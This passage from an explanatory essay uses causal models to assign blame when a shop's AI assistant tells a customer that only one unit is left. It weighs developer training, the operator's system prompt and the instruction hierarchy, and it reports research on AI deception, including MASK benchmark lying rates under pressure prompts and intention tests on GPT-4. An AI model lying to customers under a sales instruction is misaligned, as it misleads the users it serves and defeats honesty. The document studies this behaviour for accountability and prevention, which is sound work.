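In *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and Simon (1993) give taxes in a model of the economy and weather in a model of crop yields as examples of exogenous variables. In their own model of road deaths, the share of drunk drivers affects the number of accidents, which affects mortality. They make drunk driving exogenous because they believe nothing else in the model affects it. If a rise in accidents led the police to test more drivers, and this reduced drunk driving, the model would need an equation for drunk driving.

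The system prompt fails this check if the operator rewrites it after looking at sales. In the AND version with T = 1, the assistant lies exactly when the prompt reads "close the sale" (D = S), and the customer is misled exactly when the assistant lies (B = D). Suppose the operator uses that prompt exactly when misled customers are buying (S = B). These three equations form a loop with two solutions, one in which the customer is misled and one in which the customer is not, and the model doesn't determine which one holds.

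Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of a similar loop, involving a careless camper. He will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will start a forest fire in June. With a single variable for "forest fire", he goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes, so the equations have no solution. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June removes the problem.

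The same fix works for the shop. Let S₁, D₁ and B₁ describe the first month and S₂, D₂ and B₂ the second, with S₂ = B₁. S₁ can stay exogenous, but S₂ is now endogenous. The intervention D₁ ← 0 leads to a neutral prompt and a truthful message in the second month, so the first month's lie is a but-for cause of the second month's false belief. If the modeller wrongly treats S₂ as background with the value 1, the intervention no longer changes the second month, and the lie does not count as a but-for cause of that belief.

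A developer who trains the next version of the model on past conversations creates the same kind of loop, because earlier messages influence later training. Neither loop matters for a single conversation, since the training and the prompt were complete before the customer typed anything. The warning signs are a circle of arrows, or an intervention that leaves a background variable unchanged when it would have changed in reality.

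### Step 3: Check that the background variables are independent

Exogenous variables often stand for influences that the modeller cannot or does not want to specify. Druzdzel and Simon note that modellers usually assume these variables are independent, meaning that learning the value of one gives no information about another. If learning the exogenous variable T helps one guess the exogenous variable S, the model has probably left out a connection.

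If an operator knows that the developer rewarded sales and writes "close the sale" to exploit that training, S depends on T and needs an equation, in the simplest case S = T. In the AND version, the list of causes stays the same, because changing either variable still stops the lie, but the predicted frequencies change. If half of all developers reward sales and half of all operators write the sales prompt, the assistant lies in a quarter of shops when S and T are independent and in half of them when S = T.

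In the OR version, adding an arrow from T to S also changes the causes. Without the arrow, the reward and the prompt form one joint cause. With S = T, the intervention T ← 0 also makes the prompt neutral, so T = 1 is a but-for cause by itself. The prompt is no longer part of a cause, because S ← 0 leaves the trained assistant lying and the pair now fails minimality. A modeller who overlooks the dependence would therefore understate the developer's role and overstate the operator's.

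A correlation between T and S in the records suggests that the causal model is missing something, for instance if sales prompts are more common in shops that use sales-trained models. A single exogenous variable with four values can account for the correlation by setting both T and S, as in the earlier example of the two arsonists. But this doesn't explain why the two go together, and intervening on T would leave S unchanged. If the operator was reacting to the training, it is better to draw an arrow from T to S.

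In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, the philosopher McDonald describes a condition called independent manipulability, which requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. This is separate from statistical independence, which concerns how often values occur together. A model should not have one variable for whether the prompt mentions sales and another for whether it says "close the sale". No prompt can say "close the sale" without mentioning sales, so an intervention that set the second variable to true and the first to false would make no sense.

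### Step 4: Check that the variable is constant over the cases compared

It is safest to treat a variable as background when it has the same value in every case being compared. Oxygen is background in most investigations of forest fires, but Halpern and Pearl say it might well matter for fires on Mount Everest.

If a background variable varies, an equation that leaves it out can become false. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* illustrates this with Alice, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things. Alice lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true there, because any red chip in the yard is scarlet. The sentence is false if the chip could have been any shade of red.

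The equation D = S is similar. It describes the AND policy with T fixed at 1, and it is accurate for shops whose assistants the developer trained to sell. If the comparison includes a shop whose assistant was trained for accuracy, "close the sale" no longer guarantees a lie. The modeller can recognise the error when two cases agree on every input to the equation but have different outcomes. The equation then needs T as well. If the aim is to explain the difference between the shops, T should also be endogenous, because an exogenous variable can predict the difference but cannot be its cause.

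Something is not background just because it stays constant. An operator may use the same prompt in all its shops, but if the inquiry is about that operator, step 1 still requires the prompt, S, to be a decision variable.

### Step 5: Move the doubtful variables and recompute

Some variables pass the earlier checks but could still be treated as either endogenous or exogenous. The modeller should calculate the verdict for every combination of these choices. Two such variables give four partitions, as T and S did in the models compared earlier, and three give eight.

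If the verdict stays the same whichever variables are moved between endogenous and exogenous, the partition needs no defence. If the verdict changes, it should be reported with the partition, for example, "Taking the training as given, and assuming that either the training or the prompt alone was enough to produce the lie, the prompt was not a cause." If two companies publish findings that seem to contradict each other only because each held the other's conduct fixed, this step was done wrong or skipped.

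### Jack and Jill

Halpern discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which moving a variable between the exogenous and endogenous sets changes who counts as a cause. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and the Republican wins easily. Neither votes. Jill would normally vote Democrat but is disgusted by the process. Jack would normally vote Republican but correctly assumes that his vote would make no difference.

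Suppose eight other people vote, all of them Republican, and the Republican keeps the seat in a tie. If Jill and four of the eight had voted Democrat, the Democrat would have won 5 to 4. Without Jill's vote, those four switches would have produced only a 4–4 tie. Jill's failure to vote and four of the Republican votes are therefore a joint cause of the Republican victory under the modified test. If Jack can also vote Democrat in the model, the same calculation applies to him, whatever his actual preference.

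If the modeller now makes Jack's and Jill's preferences exogenous, the only thing either could have done differently is vote for the party he or she prefers. This changes nothing for Jill, but Jack would have voted for the Republican, and an extra Republican vote can never help to defeat the Republican, so his staying at home is no longer part of any cause. Halpern finds the same contrast with the 2005 test, under which Jill's abstention is a cause by itself because the modeller may suppose that some Republican voters had switched.

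He thinks this result has some merit. When analysts explain a close vote in Congress, they name the swing voters and leave out the staunch supporters. But he calls making a variable exogenous a "somewhat draconian" solution. Preferences vary in strength by degree, while a variable is either exogenous or endogenous, and it is unclear how strong a preference must be before it is treated as exogenous. The same difficulty arises when the developer's reward is treated as background because most developers reward sales, since "most" could mean 60% or 99%.

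### Grading possibilities by normality

Halpern prefers to keep such variables endogenous and to rank possibilities by how normal they are. To show that Jack's abstention mattered, we have to imagine him voting Democrat, which would be highly abnormal for him. For Jill, voting Democrat would be more normal than what she did.

The normality ranking can be used to rule out causes or only to grade them. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and a witness is a world in which the outcome does not occur, which shows that something was a cause. If the ranking is used to rule out causes, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world, so Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not. If it is used only to grade them, both abstentions are causes, but Jill's is a much better one.

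Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by how normal they are, with 0 for the most normal. In their example, a hospital has a hundred doctors, and the one assigned to a patient, Billy, forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him instead. The actual world has rank 2. A world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, and one in which an unassigned doctor does so has rank 3. Only the assigned doctor's omission therefore counts as a cause of Billy's continued illness.

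In the shop example, suppose that T and S are both endogenous, that the lie needed both, and that a world's rank is the number of abnormal choices the developer and operator make in it. Suppose also that, by industry custom, rewarding sales is normal but the prompt "close the sale" is abnormal. A consumer-protection rule might make both abnormal.

| World | Rank by custom | Rank by the rule |
|---|---|---|
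| Actual: T = 1, S = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Witness for the prompt: T = 1, S = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Witness for the reward: T = 0, S = 1 | 2 | 1 |

The operator's prompt is a cause whether custom or the rule sets the norm. The developer's reward fails the strict condition if custom sets the norm, but under the rule it is as good a cause as the prompt. Grading causes avoids an all-or-nothing choice between background and foreground, and it keeps the developer's choice in the model for other questions. But the modeller now has to defend the norm as well as the division of variables into endogenous and exogenous.

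Halpern and Hitchcock themselves raise the worry that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. They reply by pointing to research on the norms that affect people's causal judgments, including what usually happens, what morality requires, what institutions permit and how a device is supposed to work. Laws are another source of norms. For example, if a seat belt is weaker than the legal standard, a court could count it as a cause of a death. These sources limit the choice of norm but don't settle it, and in the table two plausible norms lead to different conclusions about the developer.

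Halpern reports that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue normality is unnecessary, because a better choice of variables gives the same results. In the example of the bodyguard's antidote, adding a variable for whether any poison was neutralised does remove the unwanted verdict. Halpern is not persuaded that choosing better variables will always work, because no theorem guarantees it, and he thinks normality helps in the voting example.

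### Is a verdict relative to a model arbitrary?

If moving a variable between endogenous and exogenous can change the verdict, a party could choose the partition that clears it. The philosopher Ned Hall raises a related objection, using an example that Halpern simplifies. In the example, one fact determines a second, and a separate fact determines a third. A modeller can make an event count as a cause of something unrelated by replacing one of the variables with another that records whether two facts agree. Hall calls this result "plainly silly" and thinks it is no less silly when causal claims are made relative to a model.

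Halpern replies that the two models describe different situations. In the first, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, and David asks Edward. David's report causes the record of Edward's preference and has no effect on the record of Betty's. In the second, nobody asks Betty. An informant says only that Betty and Edward agree, and the record keeper works out Betty's preference from that and David's report. Here it is reasonable to say that David's report caused the record of Betty's preference. The silly verdict comes from using the second model for the first situation, and one can criticise that as a mistake about the facts.

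Halpern and Pearl call the relativity of causal claims to a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". This relativity moves the argument to which model better represents the relevant aspects of the world, which people already argue about informally and in court. Halpern and Hitchcock add that only part of a model is subjective. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. For example, an operator who treats training as background still can't choose whether the assistant would have lied under a neutral prompt.

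McDonald argues that causation is relative to more than the choice of model. Many philosophers hope to remove the relativity to models by saying that one event caused another if it is a cause in at least one apt model, where an apt model must at least have only true implications. She objects that a model's implications are true only relative to a range of background possibilities, which she calls a modal profile.

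In one of her examples, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water a plant, he eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked and biscuits are available only from 12:00 to 12:20, and the tearoom is a twenty-minute run away. If we hold the lock, the biscuit schedule and the layout of the palace fixed, he could eat biscuits or water the plant but not both, and a true model makes eating biscuits a cause of the plant's death. He could have done both if we let those facts vary, and the biscuits are then irrelevant. If every true model counted, it would, oddly, be true without qualification that eating biscuits caused the plant's death.

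McDonald concludes that causation holds relative to a modal profile. People choose which possibilities to consider, but once they have, what causes what is not up to them. She accepts that this leaves no uniquely correct causal structure. She also expects people to prefer causal claims that depend only on commonplace conditions, because such claims remain reliable in new situations. By that standard, a finding that depends on holding one unusual training run fixed is a poor guide to the next version of the assistant.

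These replies answer the objection that any verdict is acceptable, because a verdict can be plainly wrong once we state which variables are endogenous and which are exogenous. But they don't settle a dispute in which the operator holds the training fixed, the developer holds the prompt fixed, and both calculate correctly. Settling that dispute requires deciding whose conduct the inquiry is about, which depends on the inquiry's purpose.

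### Adding variables without end

A modeller can also change a model by adding variables. Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether the verdict could keep alternating as more variables are added. A lawyer could fairly object to any one model in the series if it did, but if the verdict settled, that would be a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. They left the mathematics to future work.

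Halpern considers conservative extensions, which add endogenous variables but keep the same exogenous ones and leave every relation among the old variables unchanged. Suppose P = 1 and Q = 1 both occur and neither influences the other. A modeller then adds a variable N, which is normally 1, so that Q is 0 when P and N are both 0, and 1 otherwise. While N remains 1, P and Q behave as before. But the 2005 test lets the modeller suppose that N is 0, in which case Q depends on P, so P = 1 becomes a cause of Q = 1. Adding another variable can make P = 1 no longer a cause, and adding a further one can make it a cause again. Halpern proves that the answer can alternate like this infinitely often.

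The alternation depends on N taking an abnormal value. If a world in which an added variable departs from its equation is never at least as normal as the actual world, then under the strict normality condition, conservative additions can stop a single event from being a cause but can never turn a non-cause into a cause. A pair of events that was not a cause can become one and then stop being one, but a pair that stops being a cause cannot become one again.

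Halpern admits the assumption is strong, because it treats the values the added variables actually took as normal. He thinks it is often reasonable in practice, since people usually leave a factor out of a model when it behaves as expected.

The theorem has two limits for modeling the shop. First, it concerns the 2005 test. The modified test would hold N at its actual value of 1, so P = 1 would be part of a joint cause with N = 1 rather than a cause by itself. Second, the theorem requires the exogenous variables to stay the same. Switching T or S between endogenous and exogenous changes that set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the verdict will hold, and the modeler has to recompute it as in step 5.

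## System prompts and developer instructions

A system prompt is easy to hold fixed. The operator wrote it before the customer typed anything, it stays the same throughout the conversation, and the shop can produce the exact text afterwards. If the question is whether one shop's assistant misled the customer on purpose, the modeller loses nothing by making S exogenous with the value 1, because the assistant could not have changed the prompt and its intention depends on what else it could have written in reply.

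Holding the system prompt S fixed works badly when the inquiry covers many shops. A developer may supply one model to thousands of operators, each with its own prompt. If the assistant gives false stock figures in some shops and true ones in others, training can't explain the difference because every shop uses the same model. The prompts may explain it, so S has to be endogenous. If a customer complains about the shop rather than its assistant, S has to be the operator's decision variable.

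### One policy, many prompts

The assistant reads the prompt before it answers, so its policy must specify a response to every prompt it might receive. With training fixed at T = 1 and two possible prompts, there are four policies: always give the true figure, always lie, lie only when the prompt reads "close the sale", or lie only when the prompt is neutral. In the AND version of the example, where lying requires both the sales training and the sales prompt, the assistant's policy is to lie only when the prompt reads "close the sale".

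By the same reasoning as when T and S both varied, an assistant with this policy intends the false belief only in the "close the sale" shops. So one policy can involve different intentions in different contexts. Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy who signals to submarines to get them to sail into minefields. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are to the east, and west when the mines are to the west.

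This affects what it means to call an assistant deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks every context of a game and labels a policy deceptive if it deceives in any of them. The shop's assistant would get that label even if it were used only in shops with a neutral prompt. The label is useful to a developer deciding whether to release the model, but it would mislead an investigator looking at a single conversation in a neutral shop. The algorithm also needs a list of contexts. Their games have only a few, but nobody can list every system prompt an operator might write. For larger problems, they suggest sampling contexts at random.

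Ward and colleagues diagram a chat in which a language model observes a prompt, which is a chance variable, and chooses a message. The user then responds, and the model's payoff depends on the response. We can use this diagram to ask what GPT-4 intended when its system prompt gave it the goal of making the user say "banana". But the diagram can't represent the intention of the researchers who wrote that prompt, because it has no decision variable for them, even though GPT-4 had the goal only because they set it.

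### A prompt with the wrong stock figure

So far the prompt has given the assistant a goal, and the assistant has known the stock level from another source. Now suppose the assistant's only stock figure comes from the prompt. The warehouse still holds forty units, but the operator writes "one unit left" and gives no instruction about closing sales. When the customer asks how many remain, the assistant answers that this is the last one, and the customer believes it.

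A deceiver must not believe the false proposition, and Sahbane and colleagues judge belief by behaviour. The assistant answers as it would if it had seen a single unit on the shelf, and it would have said "forty" if the prompt had listed forty units. By that test it believes that one unit is left, so it does not deceive the customer. In the AND version it doesn't intend the customer to hold a false belief either, because without a sales instruction its payoff depends on accuracy.

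If the prompt is exogenous, the model therefore contains a deceived customer but no deceiver. People often pass on false information in good faith, so a customer can be misled without a deceiver. Here, though, somebody chose the false figure, and the model has no variable for that choice.

Suppose instead that the prompt is the operator's decision variable, with the options "one unit left" and "forty units left". The operator earns 10 from the sale if the customer holds the false belief and 2 otherwise, so writing the false figure earns 10 and writing the true one earns 2. The true figure would also earn 10 if the customer were certain to hold the false belief anyway, so the operator intends the false belief. The operator doesn't believe what it wrote, because it would have written "one unit left" whether the shelf held one unit or forty. With the customer's purchase added as before, all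 three conditions for deception hold, and the operator is the deceiver.

The operator deceives the assistant too. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends the necessary steps towards its goal, so a robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans. The assistant's message is such a step. If the assistant were certain to say "this is the last one" whatever the prompt said, the operator could write the true figure and still earn 10. So the operator intentionally causes the assistant's message, and the assistant has a false belief about the stock that the operator does not share.

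The operator may be innocent of deception even if the prompt is modelled as its decision. Suppose an employee misread the stock sheet, believed that one unit was left, and would have written "forty" after reading it correctly. Then the operator believes the proposition too, and nobody deceived anyone, whether S is exogenous or a decision. To distinguish this case from the dishonest one, the modeller needs a variable for what the operator saw, separate from the true stock level. If a database fills in the figure automatically, the figure follows an equation and is a chance variable. The operator's decision is then something else, such as whether to keep using a database it knows is faulty.

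The difference also matters for prevention. Sahbane and colleagues tested a method called shielding, which checks candidate policies during training and adopts a higher-reward one only if it does not deceive. In two small games, shielding produced the best honest policy. It would not help the customer here, because an assistant that repeats the figure in its prompt already passes the check. Preventing the customer's false belief requires changing what the operator writes or giving the assistant a second source for the stock level.

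### Goals and facts need separate variables

The model needs separate variables for "close the sale" and "one unit left", because the first makes the assistant a deceiver and the second makes it a victim of deception. An operator might put either in a prompt, and a modeller could easily let S = 1 stand for both. Let G = 1 if the prompt says "close the sale", and let F = 1 if it gives the stock as one and F = 0 if it gives the stock as forty. In the AND version with T = 1, the assistant says "this is the last one" if either G or F is 1, so D = G OR F.

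| Prompt | G | F | Assistant's message | Does the assistant deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, stock given as forty | 0 | 0 | forty | No |
| "Close the sale", stock given as forty | 1 | 0 | the last one | Yes |
| Neutral, stock given as one | 0 | 1 | the last one | No, it is mistaken |
| "Close the sale", stock given as one | 1 | 1 | the last one | Depends on the test for belief |

In the last row, the assistant would have said "this is the last one" even if the prompt had given the stock as forty. Its message doesn't depend on the stock figure, so under the behavioural definition it does not believe that one unit is left, and it counts as deceiving the customer. But if it were asked how many units there were, with no pressure to sell, it would answer "one". That matches what it told the customer, so on that evidence it was sincere. The behavioural test better predicts what the assistant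 will do in the next shop, where the figure may be correct, but the neutral question seems fairer for a finding about this conversation.

In one of Ward and colleagues' demonstrations with GPT-4, now an old model, adding a fact to the system prompt changed the model's plan but not its goal. The researchers kept the goal of getting the user to say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". They also asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it steered the user towards "banana".

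The C-4 translation case was a less clean test, because GPT-4's refusal shows what it had intended only if the user's added sentence guaranteed his knowledge and changed nothing else. On one of the two explanations already mentioned, the sentence changed GPT-4's beliefs about the facts, and on the other it changed GPT-4's goals. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention if the system would choose the best policy under every intervention and would change its policy only for a strict gain. The proof compares policies using a single set of payoffs, so it does not cover a case where the added sentence also changes the payoffs.

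A control prompt would help separate these explanations. The user's mention of an apple served as a control for the "banana" goal. For C-4, the user could name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, its refusal would be poor evidence that it had meant to teach the user anything.

The shop's assistant could be tested in the same way. The tester keeps G = 1 and F = 0 and adds a line saying that the customer has already read that one unit is left. If the assistant then gives the true figure, this is some evidence that it intended the false belief. But the line might also make the assistant more careful about stock figures in general, so the tester should run the prompt again with a line saying instead that the customer has already read the correct figure. If the assistant switches to the truth there too, the switch is only weak evidence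 of its intention.

### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models contradict their own beliefs when a prompt gives them a reason to. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a "pressure prompt" that describes a situation in which a false answer would be useful. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong poverty rate with and without pressure counts as inaccurate but honest.

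Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because such a prompt might change what the model believes. In terms of the shop example, they vary the goal G and avoid changing beliefs through the facts F. The original shop example would fit well in their benchmark, but a prompt that falsely says one unit is left would not belong. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of pressure prompt. In one type, the system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to give the user a false account. This type needs no neutral questions, since the facts are already in the prompt.

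Of the 30 models tested, none in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. In most of the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or held no consistent belief about it. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

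These rates describe models from early 2025 and before, several of which are no longer in general use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 among the models it removed from ChatGPT in 2026. The rates also contain some measurement error. Another language model did the scoring, and its results agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, its answers matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases.

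The comparison between models treats the prompt as background, because every model faced the same pressure prompts. The gap between 26.6% and 63.0% therefore reflects differences between the models, and training is the obvious candidate. But most of the counted lies also depended on the prompt, because the same model gave a different answer without the pressure. This looks more like the AND version of the shop than the OR version, since it took both the sales prompt and a model that would follow it. It is only a resemblance, because two companies' models differ in many ways besides how their developers rewarded honesty, and the neutral question was not always the pressure prompt with one sentence changed.

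Ren and colleagues also changed the system prompt directly, adding an instruction above the original prompt to answer in an "honest and truthful" way. The honesty score rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for Llama-2-13B, two small models from 2023, but both still lied often. The change was not the intervention S ← 0, because the pressure to lie remained in the prompt. Neither value of S represents this kind of mixed prompt, which resembles a shop's prompt that says both "close the sale" and "be honest". The result shows that a general appeal to honesty prevented some lies even when the prompt still gave a reason to lie, but not how many lies would remain if the operator deleted that reason.

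The benchmark does not apply the intention test. It builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not check for it in each answer. Its results give some support to treating a model as though it maximised payoffs. The benchmark estimates how much each model values honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, over dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect, by asking it to choose between outcomes. Models that valued honesty more lied less often, but the correlation was moderate, so a payoff of 10 or 2 is still a simplification.

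### What the developer lets operators say

A model's developer decides which instructions the model should follow before an operator writes a prompt for it. OpenAI (2025) sets out these decisions in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Its terms can mislead anyone building a causal model, because OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on its models. In these terms, the shop is the developer. A "developer message" is the operator's system prompt, and a "system message" is text that OpenAI adds. Anyone who read a conversation log and attributed the "developer message" to the company that trained the model would assign S to the wrong party.

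The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions at five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one. Nobody outside OpenAI can override root or system rules. An operator can override a user-level default only with an explicit instruction, but can override a guideline by implication. For example, a request to talk like a pirate sets aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of the revisions list no changes to this ranking.

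Suppose a developer using this ranking requires the assistant to give accurate stock figures. The table shows how an assistant that followed the ranking exactly would answer the customer.

| Level of the accuracy rule | Prompt says "close the sale" | Prompt says "tell customers it is the last one" |
|---|---|---|
| Root or system | forty | forty |
| Developer- or user-level default | forty | the last one |
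| Guideline | could go either way | the last one |

"Close the sale" is not an explicit request for a false figure, so it can't override a user-level default. S needs a third value for a prompt that contains such a request. If the operator wrote that explicit instruction and the developer had made accuracy a user-level default, the false belief depended on both choices, because a root-level rule would also have prevented the lie. The developer's decision to let operators override the rule is then a but-for cause, provided the modeller includes it as an endogenous variable. Local law can also matter, because under OpenAI's root rules its models should avoid behaviour that could violate laws, and some false claims about scarcity are illegal.

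Models don't always follow written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, the operator tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and the user asks for three. Only a reply with one haiku complies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the 596 conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

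The authors warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which don't reflect how important or how common each situation is. The prompts cover everyday situations and leave out attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, including its own. Still, even at the best score, the model did something other than what the document asks in about one conversation in nine. The equation for D should therefore come from testing the assistant with different prompts. A modeller who copies it from the developer's published rules may well get the wrong causes.

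The rules can't do much about the false stock figure either. OpenAI's August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, but an assistant whose only information comes from the prompt can't discover that "one unit left" is false. A stock lookup tool would help. In OpenAI's format, its result would arrive as a separate tool message, so anyone reading the log could tell whether a false figure came from the operator's text or from the lookup.

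Messages labelled as the assistant's need the same care, because OpenAI lets operators submit conversations with "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. An operator could insert an earlier reply saying that one unit is left, and the model might then repeat it. The inserted reply is the operator's decision, despite its label, and only the repetition is the assistant's.

### A rule that reaches both the training and the prompt

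A developer can give an assistant the same rule through both training and a system message. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow the Model Spec and can also include some of its rules in a system message at the start of a conversation. A modeller who makes training (T) and the system message (S) separate exogenous variables would then treat two effects of one decision as independent.

Suppose the developer sells a version of its model for shops, with a rule that completed sales matter more than exact stock figures. It rewards the model for following the rule and gives every shop a prompt that says "close the sale". Let L = 1 if the developer has this rule and L = 0 if not, with T = L and S = L. L has to be endogenous in Ward and colleagues' framework because of the independence requirement.

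In the AND version, L = 1, T = 1 and S = 1 are each but-for causes of the false belief. In the OR version, as before, neither T ← 0 nor S ← 0 alone stops the lie, but L ← 0 changes both T and S, so the assistant tells the truth. The rule (L = 1) is therefore a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, while the reward (T = 1) and the prompt (S = 1) form a joint cause and have degree 1/2 each. A model without L would still include the joint cause but would omit the one decision that could have prevented the lie. It would also predict the wrong frequency of lies, like a model that leaves out an arrow from T to S.

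If an operator writes its prompt to match the model's training, changing the training would change the prompt. Under a common rule, the developer could retrain the model for accuracy and the ready-made prompt would still include "close the sale". In the OR version, the lies would then continue until somebody changed the prompt as well. So if a developer has ever retrained its model without revising its other materials, checking whether the prompts changed is a good way to tell the two structures apart.

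The operator may also have had a choice about whether to keep the ready-made sentence. Let E = 1 if the operator keeps it and E = 0 if the operator deletes it, so that S = L AND E. Keeping the sentence is a but-for cause of the false belief in the AND version, while in the OR version it is part of a joint cause with the training, and the operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Because E is a decision variable, one can also ask whether the operator kept the sentence to mislead customers.

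That question makes no sense if the shop never saw the sentence. OpenAI notes that its customers may not know that a system message exists or what it says. Such text should be attributed to the developer, even though the assistant reads it alongside the operator's prompt, and S should stand only for what the operator wrote. Otherwise the model might imply that a shop intended the effect of an instruction it could not have read.

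## Training data and training rewards

An investigator can test the effect of a system prompt by deleting it and asking the assistant the same question again. Training is harder to test because its effects lie in billions of parameters, so somebody has to train another model to find out what different training would have produced. Treating the training reward T as exogenous avoids this work, but it also removes the developer from the list of causes, as before. How this choice affects conclusions about intent depends on whether the trained model still changes its behaviour when lying no longer brings a benefit.

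### Three ways to represent training

If T is exogenous, the modeller takes the parameters as given, and the assistant's policy is a fixed rule that turns a stock figure and a prompt into a message. This choice suits questions about one released version of a model, because nobody changes its parameters between customers. If T is the developer's decision variable, the modeller can also ask what the developer intended.

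The third option is to include the policy in the model, with training as its cause. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. For the message D, the mechanism variable M is the assistant's policy, and its values are the four policies described earlier, such as "always lie". T determines M, and M and the prompt S together determine D.

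| Version | Policy M if T = 1 | Policy M if T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | lie only if the prompt reads "close the sale" | always give the true figure |
| OR | always lie | lie only if the prompt reads "close the sale" |

These policies give the same messages as D = T AND S and D = T OR S, and whether T and S count as causes doesn't change. But M, the policy, is endogenous, so it can be a cause too. In the OR version, the policy is a cause of the false belief, because setting M to "always give the true figure" removes that belief. Neither the reward nor the prompt is a cause by itself.

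Neither value of T produces that truthful policy in the OR version, so a developer can correctly say that rewarding accuracy would not have stopped this lie. Other training might still have stopped it, so T may need a third value, such as a reward for accuracy even under sales prompts. If that training yields the truthful policy, T = 1 becomes a but-for cause by itself. The prompt then no longer counts as part of the cause, because the pair of T and S is no longer minimal.

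### Interventions before and after the policy is settled

A pre-policy intervention happens before a party chooses its policy, so the party can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens after that choice, so the policy stays the same even if it no longer makes sense.

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so it chooses right.

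Suppose somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9. If the mouse has already settled on going right and doesn't know about the change, it finds the cheese only 30% of the time. If the change lasts for many rounds and the mouse learns from them, it switches to the left and finds the cheese 70% of the time again.

The intervention B ← 0 in the shop was post-policy. The customer saw the warehouse count, and the assistant still wrote its false message. In the pre-policy version, the developer would train the assistant on customers who had all seen the count.

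The distinction does not affect the payoff version of the intention test, which is only a calculation by the modeller. In the behavioural version, though, the system must have a chance to adapt once the outcome is guaranteed. Telling a person that the outcome is guaranteed is usually enough. Researchers disagree about whether telling a trained model is enough or whether it must be retrained.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

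Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its creation process together form an agent.

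They draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. After training, the policy is frozen, so it does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If its actions had had those effects during training, the training process would have produced a different policy.

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for testing whether the assistant's message D is a decision variable. The modeler changes how the payoff depends on its causes and checks whether the policy for D changes, then repeats the test with D's own effects cut off. If the policy changes only in the first test, it was responding because of D's effects, and D counts as a decision.

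The developer could apply this test to the shop by retraining the assistant. In the AND version with a sales prompt, rewarding sales produces the lie and rewarding accuracy produces the truth. If the message reached no customer and had no influence on the reward, changing the reward would not change the message. D is therefore a decision of the system that includes the training. If the parameters are frozen and the assistant ignores changed payoffs, it fails the first step of the test, and D is only a chance variable. So far we have treated D as the assistant's decision even when T is exogenous, which is wrong for such an assistant. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable's type depends on which other variables the modeller includes.

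Ward and colleagues start from the same idea of an agent but reach a different view of language models. They argue that GPT-4 adapts to the text it is given, across tasks as varied as programming, translation and general knowledge, and so comes close enough to a system that picks the best policy under every intervention. Their aspirin and "banana" demonstrations depend on this claim, because only the text changed between replies. If they are right, an investigator can hold the training fixed and still find intent in the model.

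The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Kenton and colleagues make their claim about most reinforcement-learning agents, not every trained system. They also count humans as agents, and note that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences. A language model can also be told this in ordinary language.

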